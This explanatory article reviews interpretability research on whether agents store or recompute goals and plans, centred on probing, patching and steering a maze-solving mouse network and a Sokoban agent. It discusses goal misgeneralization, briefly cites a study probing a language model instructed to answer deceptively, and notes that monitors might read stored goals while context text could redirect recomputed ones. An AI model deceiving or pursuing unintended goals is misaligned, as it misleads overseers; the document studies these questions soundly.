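# How an AI Agent's Internal Goals and Plans Change During an Episode

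## Goals, plans and where a network can keep them

An AI agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Many agents choose their actions with a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through a series of layers. As the network runs, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks work internally, have found activations that track what an agent is heading for or what it will do many moves later. It is much less clear how these activations change during a task.

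A simulated mouse crosses a maze to a piece of cheese in thirty steps. It turns right at step 1 and left at step 25, both times towards the cheese. An observer would say it was after the cheese all along, but several different things could have happened inside the network that controls it. The network may have computed a target at step 1 and carried it forward to step 25 (*persistence*), or computed the same target afresh from the maze at every step (*recomputation*). The content of a stored target may have changed during the episode (*revision*), or other information may have replaced it, so that it could no longer be recovered from where it was stored (*overwriting*). Or the mouse may have had no target at step 25, because it was in a corridor with only one way to go.

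### Episodes, goals and plans

An *episode* is one run of a task from start to finish. It consists of *steps*, and on each step the agent observes once and then acts. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze task in which the agent is a mouse. On each step, the mouse receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or nothing. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$.

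A *goal* is the outcome that the agent's behaviour serves, and a *subgoal* is an intermediate aim on the way to it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a grid in which a locked door blocked the path to the goal square. The model had to fetch a key first, with a limit of thirty steps, and it succeeded in every run. Fetching the key was a subgoal because it was useful only for getting through the door.

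In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. They add a stricter definition for a plan that a network "causally represents". Given the network's current state $z_t$ and a later situation $s_k$, some simple model $m$, such as a logistic regression, must be able to predict the action $a_k$ that the agent will take there. Changing $z_t$ must also change that action in the way $m$ predicts. *Look-ahead* is any computation about future moves or words that affects the present choice. A represented plan need not affect the present choice, but it must affect later actions, whereas an agent can look ahead, act, and keep nothing of what it worked out.

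Likewise, a *goal representation* is activity inside the network that both encodes what the agent is heading for and influences what it does. A network that merely encodes the cheese's position, as it does the walls, meets only the first condition.

A goal representation also doesn't have to match the goal in the input. The mouse receives an image with no stated goal, and its tendency to move towards cheese comes from training. The language model of Arghal and colleagues reads an instruction on every step to reach the square marked G in as few moves as possible. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now served no purpose, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They conjecture that associations from training, where keys tend to mean progress in a game, competed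 with the goal in the prompt. If so, something besides the stated goal influenced the model's actions, and rereading the prompt would not have revealed it because the wording of the goal had not changed.

### What each architecture can carry from one step to the next

Whether a goal can persist at all depends first on how the network is built, and here three designs matter.

A *feedforward* network computes its action from the current observation $o_t$ alone, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t)$, and none of its activations carry over to the next step. The maze mouse has a network of this type. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), who trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left out the recurrent parts of the design they borrowed. They also did not feed it a stack of recent frames, a common way to give such a network a short memory. Any goal representation in the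 mouse at step 25 must therefore have been computed at step 25. The maze does persist between steps, and each new image shows the mouse in the position its earlier choices led to, so its behaviour can look as steady as that of an agent with a memory.

A *recurrent* network also passes a set of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next: $h_t = f(o_t, h_{t-1})$, and the action depends on $h_t$. The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues has 192 such numbers for every square of a ten-by-ten board, or 19,200 in total. These numbers could hold a goal or plan for a whole episode, but a recurrent network can also work everything out from the current board, which is fully visible in Sokoban, without using what it stored.

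The *transformer*, the design behind current language models, is harder to classify. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does the following:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately, and attention brings in information from other tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for lay readers that attention can draw on the current token and earlier ones but never later ones, and that each run of the model produces one new token using only the weights and the text so far.

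An agent built on a transformer can therefore carry information between steps in its text, including earlier observations, its own actions and any reasoning it wrote down. It can also use the activations of earlier tokens. The software normally stores these to avoid recomputing them, and adding text doesn't change them because no token reads from later ones. Running the model again on the same text would reproduce them all, so in one sense the text is a transformer's only memory. But an early token's activations can hold a conclusion that the model reached there and never put into words, and the model can use that conclusion at a later token without deriving it again. This counts as persistence in the sense used here.

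Each layer can read only what earlier tokens had computed up to the layer below it. The lower layers of later tokens therefore can't use a result that first appears near the top of the network, unless the model writes it out as a word and reads it back in.

All of this is an upper limit, and the way researchers set up an agent can lower it. Arghal and colleagues showed their model only the current grid at each step, with no record of earlier moves, so between steps that agent has no more memory than the mouse, whether or not it is a transformer. In the key-and-door version, the prompt had to state whether the agent was carrying the key, because the model had no other source for that information. Supplying the history doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. In trials where fog hid part of the grid, the researchers included the full conversation history, but the model still reasoned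 almost entirely about its present position, backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same.

### Four ways to read or edit a network

Lincroft and colleagues usefully distinguish techniques that show what a model represents, such as probes, from techniques that show what it uses, such as patching, steering and ablation.

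A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's activations. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one to read from the hidden state which way a box would next leave each square. In its simplest, linear form, a probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ from the activations $h$, where researchers fit $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

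A powerful probe may also compute a feature itself instead of reading it from the network. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes the warning that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use. This matters for plans because, if the activations encode the whole maze, the probe might solve the maze itself and lead researchers to credit the network with the solution. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. A low score on the real labels does not prove that the network has no plan, since the probe may be too weak to find it.

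*Activation patching* replaces some activations in one run with those from another, to see whether the output changes. In the standard example, from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers save activations while a model reads "The Louvre is in", insert some of them while it reads "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a change indicates that the inserted activations deal with the landmark rather than, say, the fact that the sentence is in English.

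The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For instance, if either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, so a search for necessary parts will miss both.

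*Steering* adds a chosen vector $v$ to a network's activations $h$ to change its behaviour in a particular way, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Mini and colleagues took the maze network's activations with cheese present, subtracted those without it, and found that removing this difference from later runs often made the mouse ignore the cheese. A steering effect is good evidence that the vector influences behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the vector means, because steering can disturb several features at once, as Barez and colleagues caution.

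*Ablation* means zeroing or removing part of a network's activity to see what depends on it. For example, researchers might silence a single attention unit and check whether the model still places the Colosseum in Rome. Ablation is less precise than patching, since the answer may fail because the model lost the landmark, the language or the fact that a place name was due. It can also understate a part's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that compensate when the usual one is ablated, and cite a case in which they made up about 70% of the lost contribution.

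Researchers cannot tell whether a network kept a goal or recomputed it by applying any of these methods at a single step. They have to make the network's memory conflict with its current input, or stop information from passing between steps.

### Layers, steps and training

Much confusion in this literature comes from words such as "drift" and "overwriting", which researchers use for changes on quite different timescales.

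The shortest timescale is that of a single decision, as it passes through the network's layers. Lincroft and colleagues note that a word which ranks highest at layer 10 may be "overwritten by later layers". Such a change happens before the agent acts and has no bearing on whether a goal lasts from step 1 to step 25. In a language model, one decision can involve many passes through the layers, because the agent may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it acts, and each token takes its own pass. If the plan changes during that reasoning, the change still falls within a single step.

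The next timescale is the steps of an episode, which is the one the maze question concerns. A recurrent network can use the same hidden state to carry information from one step to the next and between rounds of computation within a step. The Sokoban network, for example, runs its three recurrent layers three times on every step and passes the same hidden state between rounds and between steps. Experimenters use this to give the network *thinking steps*, on which they show it the same board again and do not carry out its chosen action, so the hidden state updates while the board stays the same.

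Training is slower than either, and it changes the weights. Barez and colleagues describe features whose directions "drift" during training before they settle, and algorithms that survive while the components that implement them change. *Goal drift* happens within an episode, when the agent's behaviour shifts from serving the goal it was given to serving another. In the experiments discussed here, the weights stay fixed during an episode, so any change in the goal must come from the input or the activations. Training matters only where it explains what happens during an episode, such as why a mouse is drawn to one corner of every maze.

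### Goals that go wrong

That pull towards a corner is a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent outside its training conditions competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse in mazes with the cheese always at or near the top right. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse often went to the top right anyway, and it navigated well on the way. They also gave the idea a formal test. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new setting and its path $\tau$ satisfies

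$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

on average, meaning that the pursuit of some reward explains the path better than an unoptimised rule for reacting to observations does. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning (training by reward) and require in addition that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

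Greater competence can make an agent with a misgeneralized goal worse, though it helps an agent that fails only because it lacks skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a planner with a biased idea of reward, which pursues the wrong goal more effectively once it predicts the world better.

An agent might also start with the right goal and lose it during a long task. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how hard this is to judge from behavior alone. They rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce, then moved it to mazes where keys were plentiful. It went out of its way to collect every key. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen, with chests still unopened. This agent, too, was feedforward and had no stored goal to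 lose. A constant attraction to keys, plus new key shapes on the screen, would be enough to make its goal seem to change midway.

If an agent keeps its goal in a hidden state, a monitor could in principle read it there, and a correction to that state might last. If the agent works out its goal again at every step, a correction to its activations lasts for only one step, and any document or web page that enters its context could change the goal it arrives at.

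## How to tell a kept goal from one worked out again

Suppose a probe trained on a recurrent agent's hidden state correctly decodes the agent's goal at all thirty steps of an episode. The agent could have kept the goal from its previous state or worked it out again from each new observation, and the probe can score equally well in both cases. As long as the input shows the goal at every step, a more accurate probe won't show which happened.

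### Taking away the input or the memory

The simplest test is to hide the goal after the first step. If the agent still heads for it and a probe can still read it, the information came from earlier in the episode. But the network may not have carried that information forward, since an agent that has walked left for ten steps may keep going left because of where it now is. A good test therefore compares runs in which the agent saw different things earlier but now faces the same observation.

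Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, built a small gridworld called ForkWorld that allows this comparison. A corridor leads to a fork, and in some runs the researchers swap the effects of the "up" and "down" actions without telling the agent. When the agent first reaches the fork, it has seen nothing that could reveal the swap, and a probe for the swap scored 48%, about chance. When the agent returned after trying one arm, the fork looked the same as before, but the probe scored 97% to 100% on agents with some form of memory and 50% on an agent with none. These agents saw their goal on every step, so they remembered a fact about the controls rather than a goal, but the same design would work for a goal.

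Hiding the goal shows that an agent can store it, but the agent may do so only when it has to. A test closer to normal conditions changes the goal midway and keeps the new one visible. If the agent continues towards the old goal, it has probably stored that goal, unless its position explains the choice. An immediate switch is harder to interpret, because the agent may have worked out the goal again or updated a stored one.

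Researchers can also leave the goal in view and erase the memory, a test they have tried on the Sokoban network. In a recurrent network this means resetting the hidden state partway through an episode, and in a transformer it means deleting earlier text along with its stored activations. If the goal comes back within one step, the current input was enough to rebuild it, although the network may still have been relying on its memory until then. If recovery takes as long as the network needed at the start of the episode, the network was probably using results it had computed over earlier steps. Erasing the state also removes everything else stored in it, so the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the goal. A cleaner version replaces the state with one from a run that differs only in its goal. The memory and the input then contain different goals, and the agent's next moves show which one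 it follows.

### Editing the state once

A further test is to write a false goal into the network at one step and then stop interfering. The edit should still affect the agent several steps later if the network carries its goal forward, but its effect should disappear at the next observation if the network recomputes the goal. But the edit also changes where the agent goes, and a mouse sent into the left-hand corridor may continue left because there is no other way to go. A control run should therefore force the same first move without editing the activations.

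By editing the hidden state of a network that plays Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues could lock it into one of two equally good plans. When they pushed it towards a worse plan and then stopped, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The network may have recomputed its plan, but it could also have restored it from information the edits had missed. The researchers had edited the state only at the square that the box or agent currently occupied, and they suspect that it still held contradictory information about other squares. A third possibility is that the network kept the edited plan briefly and then improved it, which would be revision. An edit that disappears is therefore weaker evidence of recomputation than a lasting edit is of persistence.

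### Training a probe at one step and testing it at another

Cross-temporal decoding tracks how a network encodes something over time without disturbing the network. Researchers train a probe on activations from one step and test it on activations from another. The method comes from neuroscience. *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex* applied it to 50-millisecond windows of brain activity, and *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* later applied it to trained artificial networks.

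In an invented example, an agent sees a cue, "left" or "right", at step 0 and then walks down a featureless corridor to a fork without seeing the cue again. Researchers train one probe at each of steps 0, 2 and 4 to detect which cue the agent saw. They test each probe at all three steps, on episodes not used to train it. The table gives made-up accuracies in percent for three possible networks, where guessing would score 50.

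| Network | Training step | Test at step 0 | Test at step 2 | Test at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable code | 0 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| | 2 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| | 4 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Changing code | 0 | 98 | 62 | 51 |
| | 2 | 61 | 97 | 63 |
| | 4 | 50 | 62 | 96 |
| Overwritten goal | 0 | 98 | 95 | 50 |
| | 2 | 95 | 96 | 50 |
| | 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the code is stable, a probe trained at any step works at all the others. If the code changes, each probe works only at the step where it was trained, so the cue is still there but in a different form. In the last network, the cue is gone by step 4, and even a probe trained at that step can't detect it.

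A probe trained at step 0 and tested at step 4 scores about 50 for both the changing code and the overwritten goal, so we can't tell them apart from that score alone. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, count a code as changing only if the cross-time score is lower than both same-time scores. The changing code meets this test because its cross-time score of 51 is below its same-time scores of 98 and 96, but the overwritten goal fails because its cross-time score of 50 is no lower than its same-time score of 50 at step 4.

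In one experiment, monkeys saw a dot for half a second in one of four places, waited three seconds, and then looked at where it had been. The neural code for the place changed while the dot was visible and shortly afterwards, then held steady for the rest of the delay. Some neurons began to encode the place later than others, and some changed which place they responded to most. In a version with eight places, the distances between the activity patterns for different places stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.91 between the early and late periods). The memory lasted while the pattern carrying it changed, so a probe trained only on the early period would have missed much of the memory.

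A score of 50 at a late step doesn't prove that the goal is gone, either. Spaak and colleagues discuss "activity-silent" memory, in which short-lived changes in the connections between neurons may hold information without continuous firing. In a transformer, the cue may be absent from the activations at the newest token but still present in those at an earlier token, where attention can retrieve it.

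If the cue stays on the screen, a network that recomputes the goal the same way at every step will produce the stable table without any memory. The changing table can also come from either kind of network, with the same nine numbers. One network might store the cue at step 0 and transform the stored pattern as it walks. Another might reread the cue at each step and combine it with its position, encoding "left" as "keep to the left wall" at step 2 and "turn left now" at step 4. To tell them apart, researchers could swap the cue at step 3 in some episodes and check which cue the probe decodes at step 4. If it decodes the old cue, the network stored it. Decoding the new cue would rule out simple storage, though the network may have revised what it stored.

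### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

All these tests assume that the decoded information affects what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan *causally represented* only if a simple model can predict later actions from the network's state and still predicts them after researchers edit that state. Their probe for the direction in which the agent would leave each square had an F1 score of 72 out of 100 (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms), but edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended only 7% of the time. The probe for box movements had an F1 score of 86, and edits based on it worked 49% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any that did not obviously trap the box. These percentages measure whether an edit changes behaviour, so a plan worked out again at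 every step could score as well as a kept one.

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) discusses language models that write rhyming couplets, where a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Attention may simply have carried the rhyme word to the line break, and later computation may not use it from there. Language model agents can also encode the values of actions without using them.

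The control is to remove what the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truth in a language model they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of components and compared the ones the probe weighted most heavily with the ones the model's answer was most sensitive to. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components in both sets flipped the model's true-or-false answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random components.

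### Probes that score well for the wrong reason

Random labels can show when a probe is solving the task itself rather than reading the answer from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, so its high score revealed little about the network. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the random one. For a maze agent, the equivalent would be to assign each maze a random target and see whether the probe can learn it. This control is imperfect because its score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes read an untrained model.

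Sometimes the label follows from the observation, as when the goal is printed on the screen. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a correction that gives the probe a baseline $B$ with and without the activations $h$:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

If $B$ is the current observation, the difference measures what the activations add to it, but a positive result doesn't establish memory. The method measures information that a simple probe can use, and the network may have made that information usable by computing it from the current observation. For example, if a network solves the maze again at every step, a linear probe will do better on its activations than on the raw image, because the probe can't solve mazes itself. The extra information must come from the past only when the observation doesn't determine the label at all.

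Accuracy can also rise over an episode because less of the episode is left. At step 28 of 30 there are only two moves to predict, so a plan may look better without having improved. Researchers can compare states with the same number of steps remaining, or shuffle the labels among such states and check that the probe fails on them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) deals with a similar problem in a language model's written reasoning. Its probe predicted which activations would yield the right answer when copied into a prompt that asked for the answer directly. Early positions succeeded more often, so the probe could have scored well just by detecting position. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while a probe trained on labels shuffled within each position scored 0.55. In Sokoban, researchers can also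 compare plans across thinking steps, when the network computes while the board stays fixed, so any improvement must come from the computation.

### What a competent agent must remember or model

Several theorems start from how well an agent performs and derive what it must contain. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets about what will happen next. Suppose some outcome has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is identical in both cases must bet the same way in both, and averages 50% where 75% was possible. It loses a third of the achievable success. In general, if the best bet succeeds with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma$ and the agent's memory confuses such pairs in a share $q$ of the tests, its average proportional loss, or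 *regret*, is at least

$$q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}.$$

An agent with less regret than this must remember the difference. The theorem allows for random choices and occasional failures, but it covers only distinctions that the tasks test.

Yamin and colleagues prove a related result for agents that must cope with hidden changes in how the world works. If good behaviour passes through the same state in two versions of the world, and no action there is right in both, a sufficiently good agent's memory must differ between the two versions. ForkWorld meets these conditions.

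Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know about the effects of its actions. They assume a finite, fully visible environment with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other, and an agent that acts deterministically. If it achieves every goal of up to $n$ successive subgoals with a success rate at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, an observer can recover the probability $P$ of any transition from its choices alone, with an error of at most

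$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with $P = 0.5$, an agent that handles 51 subgoals with $\delta = 0.1$ reveals the probability to within about 0.11. The theorem requires $n > 1$, and the researchers also prove that agents concerned only with the next step need no such model. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which can control a room by switching the heating on below a set temperature. Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The model could be stored in the weights and stay the same from one episode to the next, and the agent might never use it to plan.

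The memory theorems also don't specify how memory is stored. Nayebi defines memory as any function of the agent's history, and even two agents that remember only what their tasks require need to match only up to a reversible recoding. That code could stay the same or change at every step. In ForkWorld, a feedforward agent that received its last few observations and actions as input succeeded in 88% of runs, against 75% and 78% for two recurrent agents, and the swap was about as easy to decode from its activations as from theirs. The feedforward agent had no hidden state and worked out the answer from the replayed history each time. When the goal stays in view, as it does in ForkWorld, two histories that end in the same observation always have the same goal, so these theorems don't require the agent to remember it.

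## Editing the goal of a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen versions of the maze mouse, varying how far from the top-right corner the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues studied the internals of one version, whose training mazes always had the cheese in the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, this mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and in a few mazes it reached neither.

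The network has 3.5 million weights and fifteen convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. Because it is feedforward, it cannot carry a goal from one step to the next. That makes it a useful reference case for what the evidence looks like when an agent stores nothing between steps.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a *decision square*, the fork where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes, making over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Some of the remaining errors must be due to chance, because the mouse draws its actions at random from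 its policy.

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when

- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- the walk from the fork to the cheese was long, or
- the cheese was far from the fork in a straight line.

Leaving out distance from the corner hurt prediction most, reducing accuracy to 75.9%. Leaving out either of the other two variables lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Those two are strongly correlated (0.886), so each can largely substitute for the other.

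The effect of straight-line distance from the fork is surprising, because a mouse that cared only about reaching the cheese quickly would ignore that distance. Mini and colleagues interpret the effect as a sign that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the pursuit. The evidence for it is weaker than for the effects of the other two distances. When they repeated the regression on thirteen of the trained networks, a longer walk always made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, but the straight-line effect was zero or reversed in four. They also tested the length of the walk directly with a pair of mazes that had the same straight-line distances, and the mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese in the maze with the longer walk.

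### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers moved the cheese around and picked out by eye eleven channels whose activity moved with it. Channel 55, for instance, has positive values where the cheese is and mostly negative values elsewhere.

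They then tested these channels by patching, replacing their activations with those from a different maze. The patch changed the mouse's most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice largely through the cheese's position, but they also carry something else, since patching sometimes changed the action even when the position was the same.

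The figure may be only forty percent because the cheese's new position sometimes lies in the same direction from the fork as the old one, and because the mouse often ignores cheese that is far from the corner anyway. When the researchers patched in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right, as it might have done with real cheese at the bottom right.

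A second measurement gave weaker results. Averaged over every free square of thirty mazes, patching changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the source maze had cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Patching eleven other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Averaging over all squares may understate the effect, since most squares are in corridors where the same move leads toward both the cheese and the corner.

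### Writing in a target by hand

The researchers also set a target directly, without using the second maze. They changed one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a chosen square, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They tuned the value by hand on a single maze. It is well outside the normal range, since the channel usually marks cheese with values around 0.6.

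To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path from the start $s_0$ to the target $s_t$ and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the edited policy gave to each correct move:

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t \mid \pi) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. These averages are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the whole path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive by correcting its mistakes.

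Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese outside the eleven channels.

Some squares were much harder to target than others. Across a hundred mazes, the path probability fell as the target moved away from the direct route between the mouse's starting point, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. The unedited mouse also rarely visits those squares, which explains part of the fall. The ratio of the edited probability to the unedited one stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped at every distance. But far from the direct route, it was often too weak to overcome the mouse's usual tendency to head for the corner.

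### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another set of edits changes the whole layer at once. The *cheese vector* is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a given maze, both recorded with the mouse at its starting square:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{cheese}, \text{start}) - A(\text{no cheese}, \text{start})$$

Subtracting this vector while the mouse is at the start gives the activations for a maze without cheese. At any other square the match is not exact, but the subtraction still worked. Across a hundred mazes, it reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent.

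Adding the cheese vector, however, had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular place, so adding it would only repeat what the network has already detected. If it represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse keener. Two other results fit the researchers' explanation. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first, and in some mazes subtracting the vector gives the same behaviour as removing the cheese. In at least one maze, subtracting it gives different behaviour, so this can't be the full explanation.

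Turner, who supervised the project, made the *top-right vector* in a similar way, by editing a maze to open a path to a higher square in the top-right corner and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, even in some mazes where it normally stopped short of it. The vector often worked in other mazes, and combining it with the cheese vector could make the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner. Unlike subtracting the cheese vector, subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, and Turner could not explain why.

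Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for reaching the corner and that the vector raises this priority. But the two mazes differ only in their walls, so the vector could equally encode an open path at the top right.

Turner had predicted, with 80% confidence, that subtracting the cheese vector would also work on at least seven of the other fourteen networks. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way to reach cheese, though one case was doubtful.

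### A goal, or a place where cheese is

The eleven channels clearly influence what the mouse does, but a goal representation must also show what the mouse is pursuing. The channels mark the cheese, and the mouse often heads for the corner instead, so reading channel 55 during an episode would reveal where the cheese was but not whether the mouse was going there. The channels are better described as holding a candidate target, which other parts of the network may or may not use.

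*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looks for the choice between cheese and corner in the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many channels there can be read as an instruction to go up, right, down or left. These channels point along the path to the cheese when it is in the top-right five-by-five squares, but often point to the corner when it is elsewhere. Individual components push for one action or another, and the mouse goes in the direction with the largest total. On this account, the mouse's "goal" is a name for whichever set of pushes is larger, and the network may never settle on a goal and then plan a route to it.

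Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether the corner was a subgoal on the way to the cheese. They put the mouse in the top-right corner with the cheese at the bottom left. If the corner were a subgoal, the mouse should then have headed for the cheese. The network assigned a probability of about 51% to moving down and less than 10% to moving left, the direction of the cheese. Because the network has no memory, placing the mouse in the corner was as good a test as letting it walk there. However, they tried very few mazes.

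Trim and Grayston also searched a convolutional layer in the network's second block by eye for a channel that responded only to the cheese, and found none. This doesn't contradict the evidence for the eleven channels. They suggest that the network may pick out the cheese only at a deeper layer, which would fit the location of channel 55.

Later work has mostly turned to other agents or to training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the task with fixed-size mazes and a simpler layout to study how to train an agent that does not misgeneralize. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is closer to the editing experiments. It studied a maze agent that could pursue four kinds of object, and found that the agent used the same channels for all of them. Over an episode, the activity in these channels followed nearly the same curve whichever object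 was the target, but at a higher or lower level. Researchers could send the agent to a different object by adding a constant to the activations, without writing in a location.

*MultiSTEVE-1s*, released in 2026, provides 140 variants of a Minecraft agent and tools for examining them. The original agent had killed villagers standing under leaves because it mistook them for tree trunks. An observer might have thought this recognition error was a newly acquired violent goal. The cheese vector raises the same difficulty, because a mouse will walk past cheese in the same way whether it can't detect it or doesn't want it.

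### From one step to the next

None of these edits lasted on its own. Each new image produces a completely new set of activations, so the researchers had to reapply the edits every time the network ran, at every square the mouse reached.

Suppose the mouse reaches a fork at step 12, with cheese a few squares to the left and the corner some distance to the right. Without an edit, the network gives the left turn a probability of 0.81, the median that Mini and colleagues measured at such forks. If they subtract the cheese vector at this step only, the probability drops to 0.03, also the measured median, and the mouse goes right.

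At step 13 the network runs unedited on an image of the mouse one square into the right-hand branch. Its activations are the same as if the mouse had wandered there by chance, which follows from the architecture and needs no measurement. The mouse's next move can only be guessed. The cheese is still close, so the mouse may turn back, and at step 14 it would then face the same fork, in the same image, with the same probability of 0.81. It may instead continue right, moving further from the cheese with every step. The regression suggests that the cheese's influence would then weaken, although the regression covered only choices made at forks.

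If the mouse continues in the new direction after one edited step, that edit has changed its whole route. To an observer, the mouse would seem to have changed its mind and stuck to its decision, but only its position would have carried over to the later steps.

The mouse's apparent goal can change without any edit. The network's choices don't depend on the history of an episode, so the researchers could run it with the mouse at each square in turn and map what it would do. In one such map, the mouse goes to the cheese from nearby squares and otherwise takes the path towards the top right. A mouse heading for the corner could therefore turn aside if it came close to the cheese. Whether its goal has then changed depends partly on how its behaviour is described. It might be switching goals or following a fixed rule that values both places and weighs them by distance, and neither description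 requires a stored goal.

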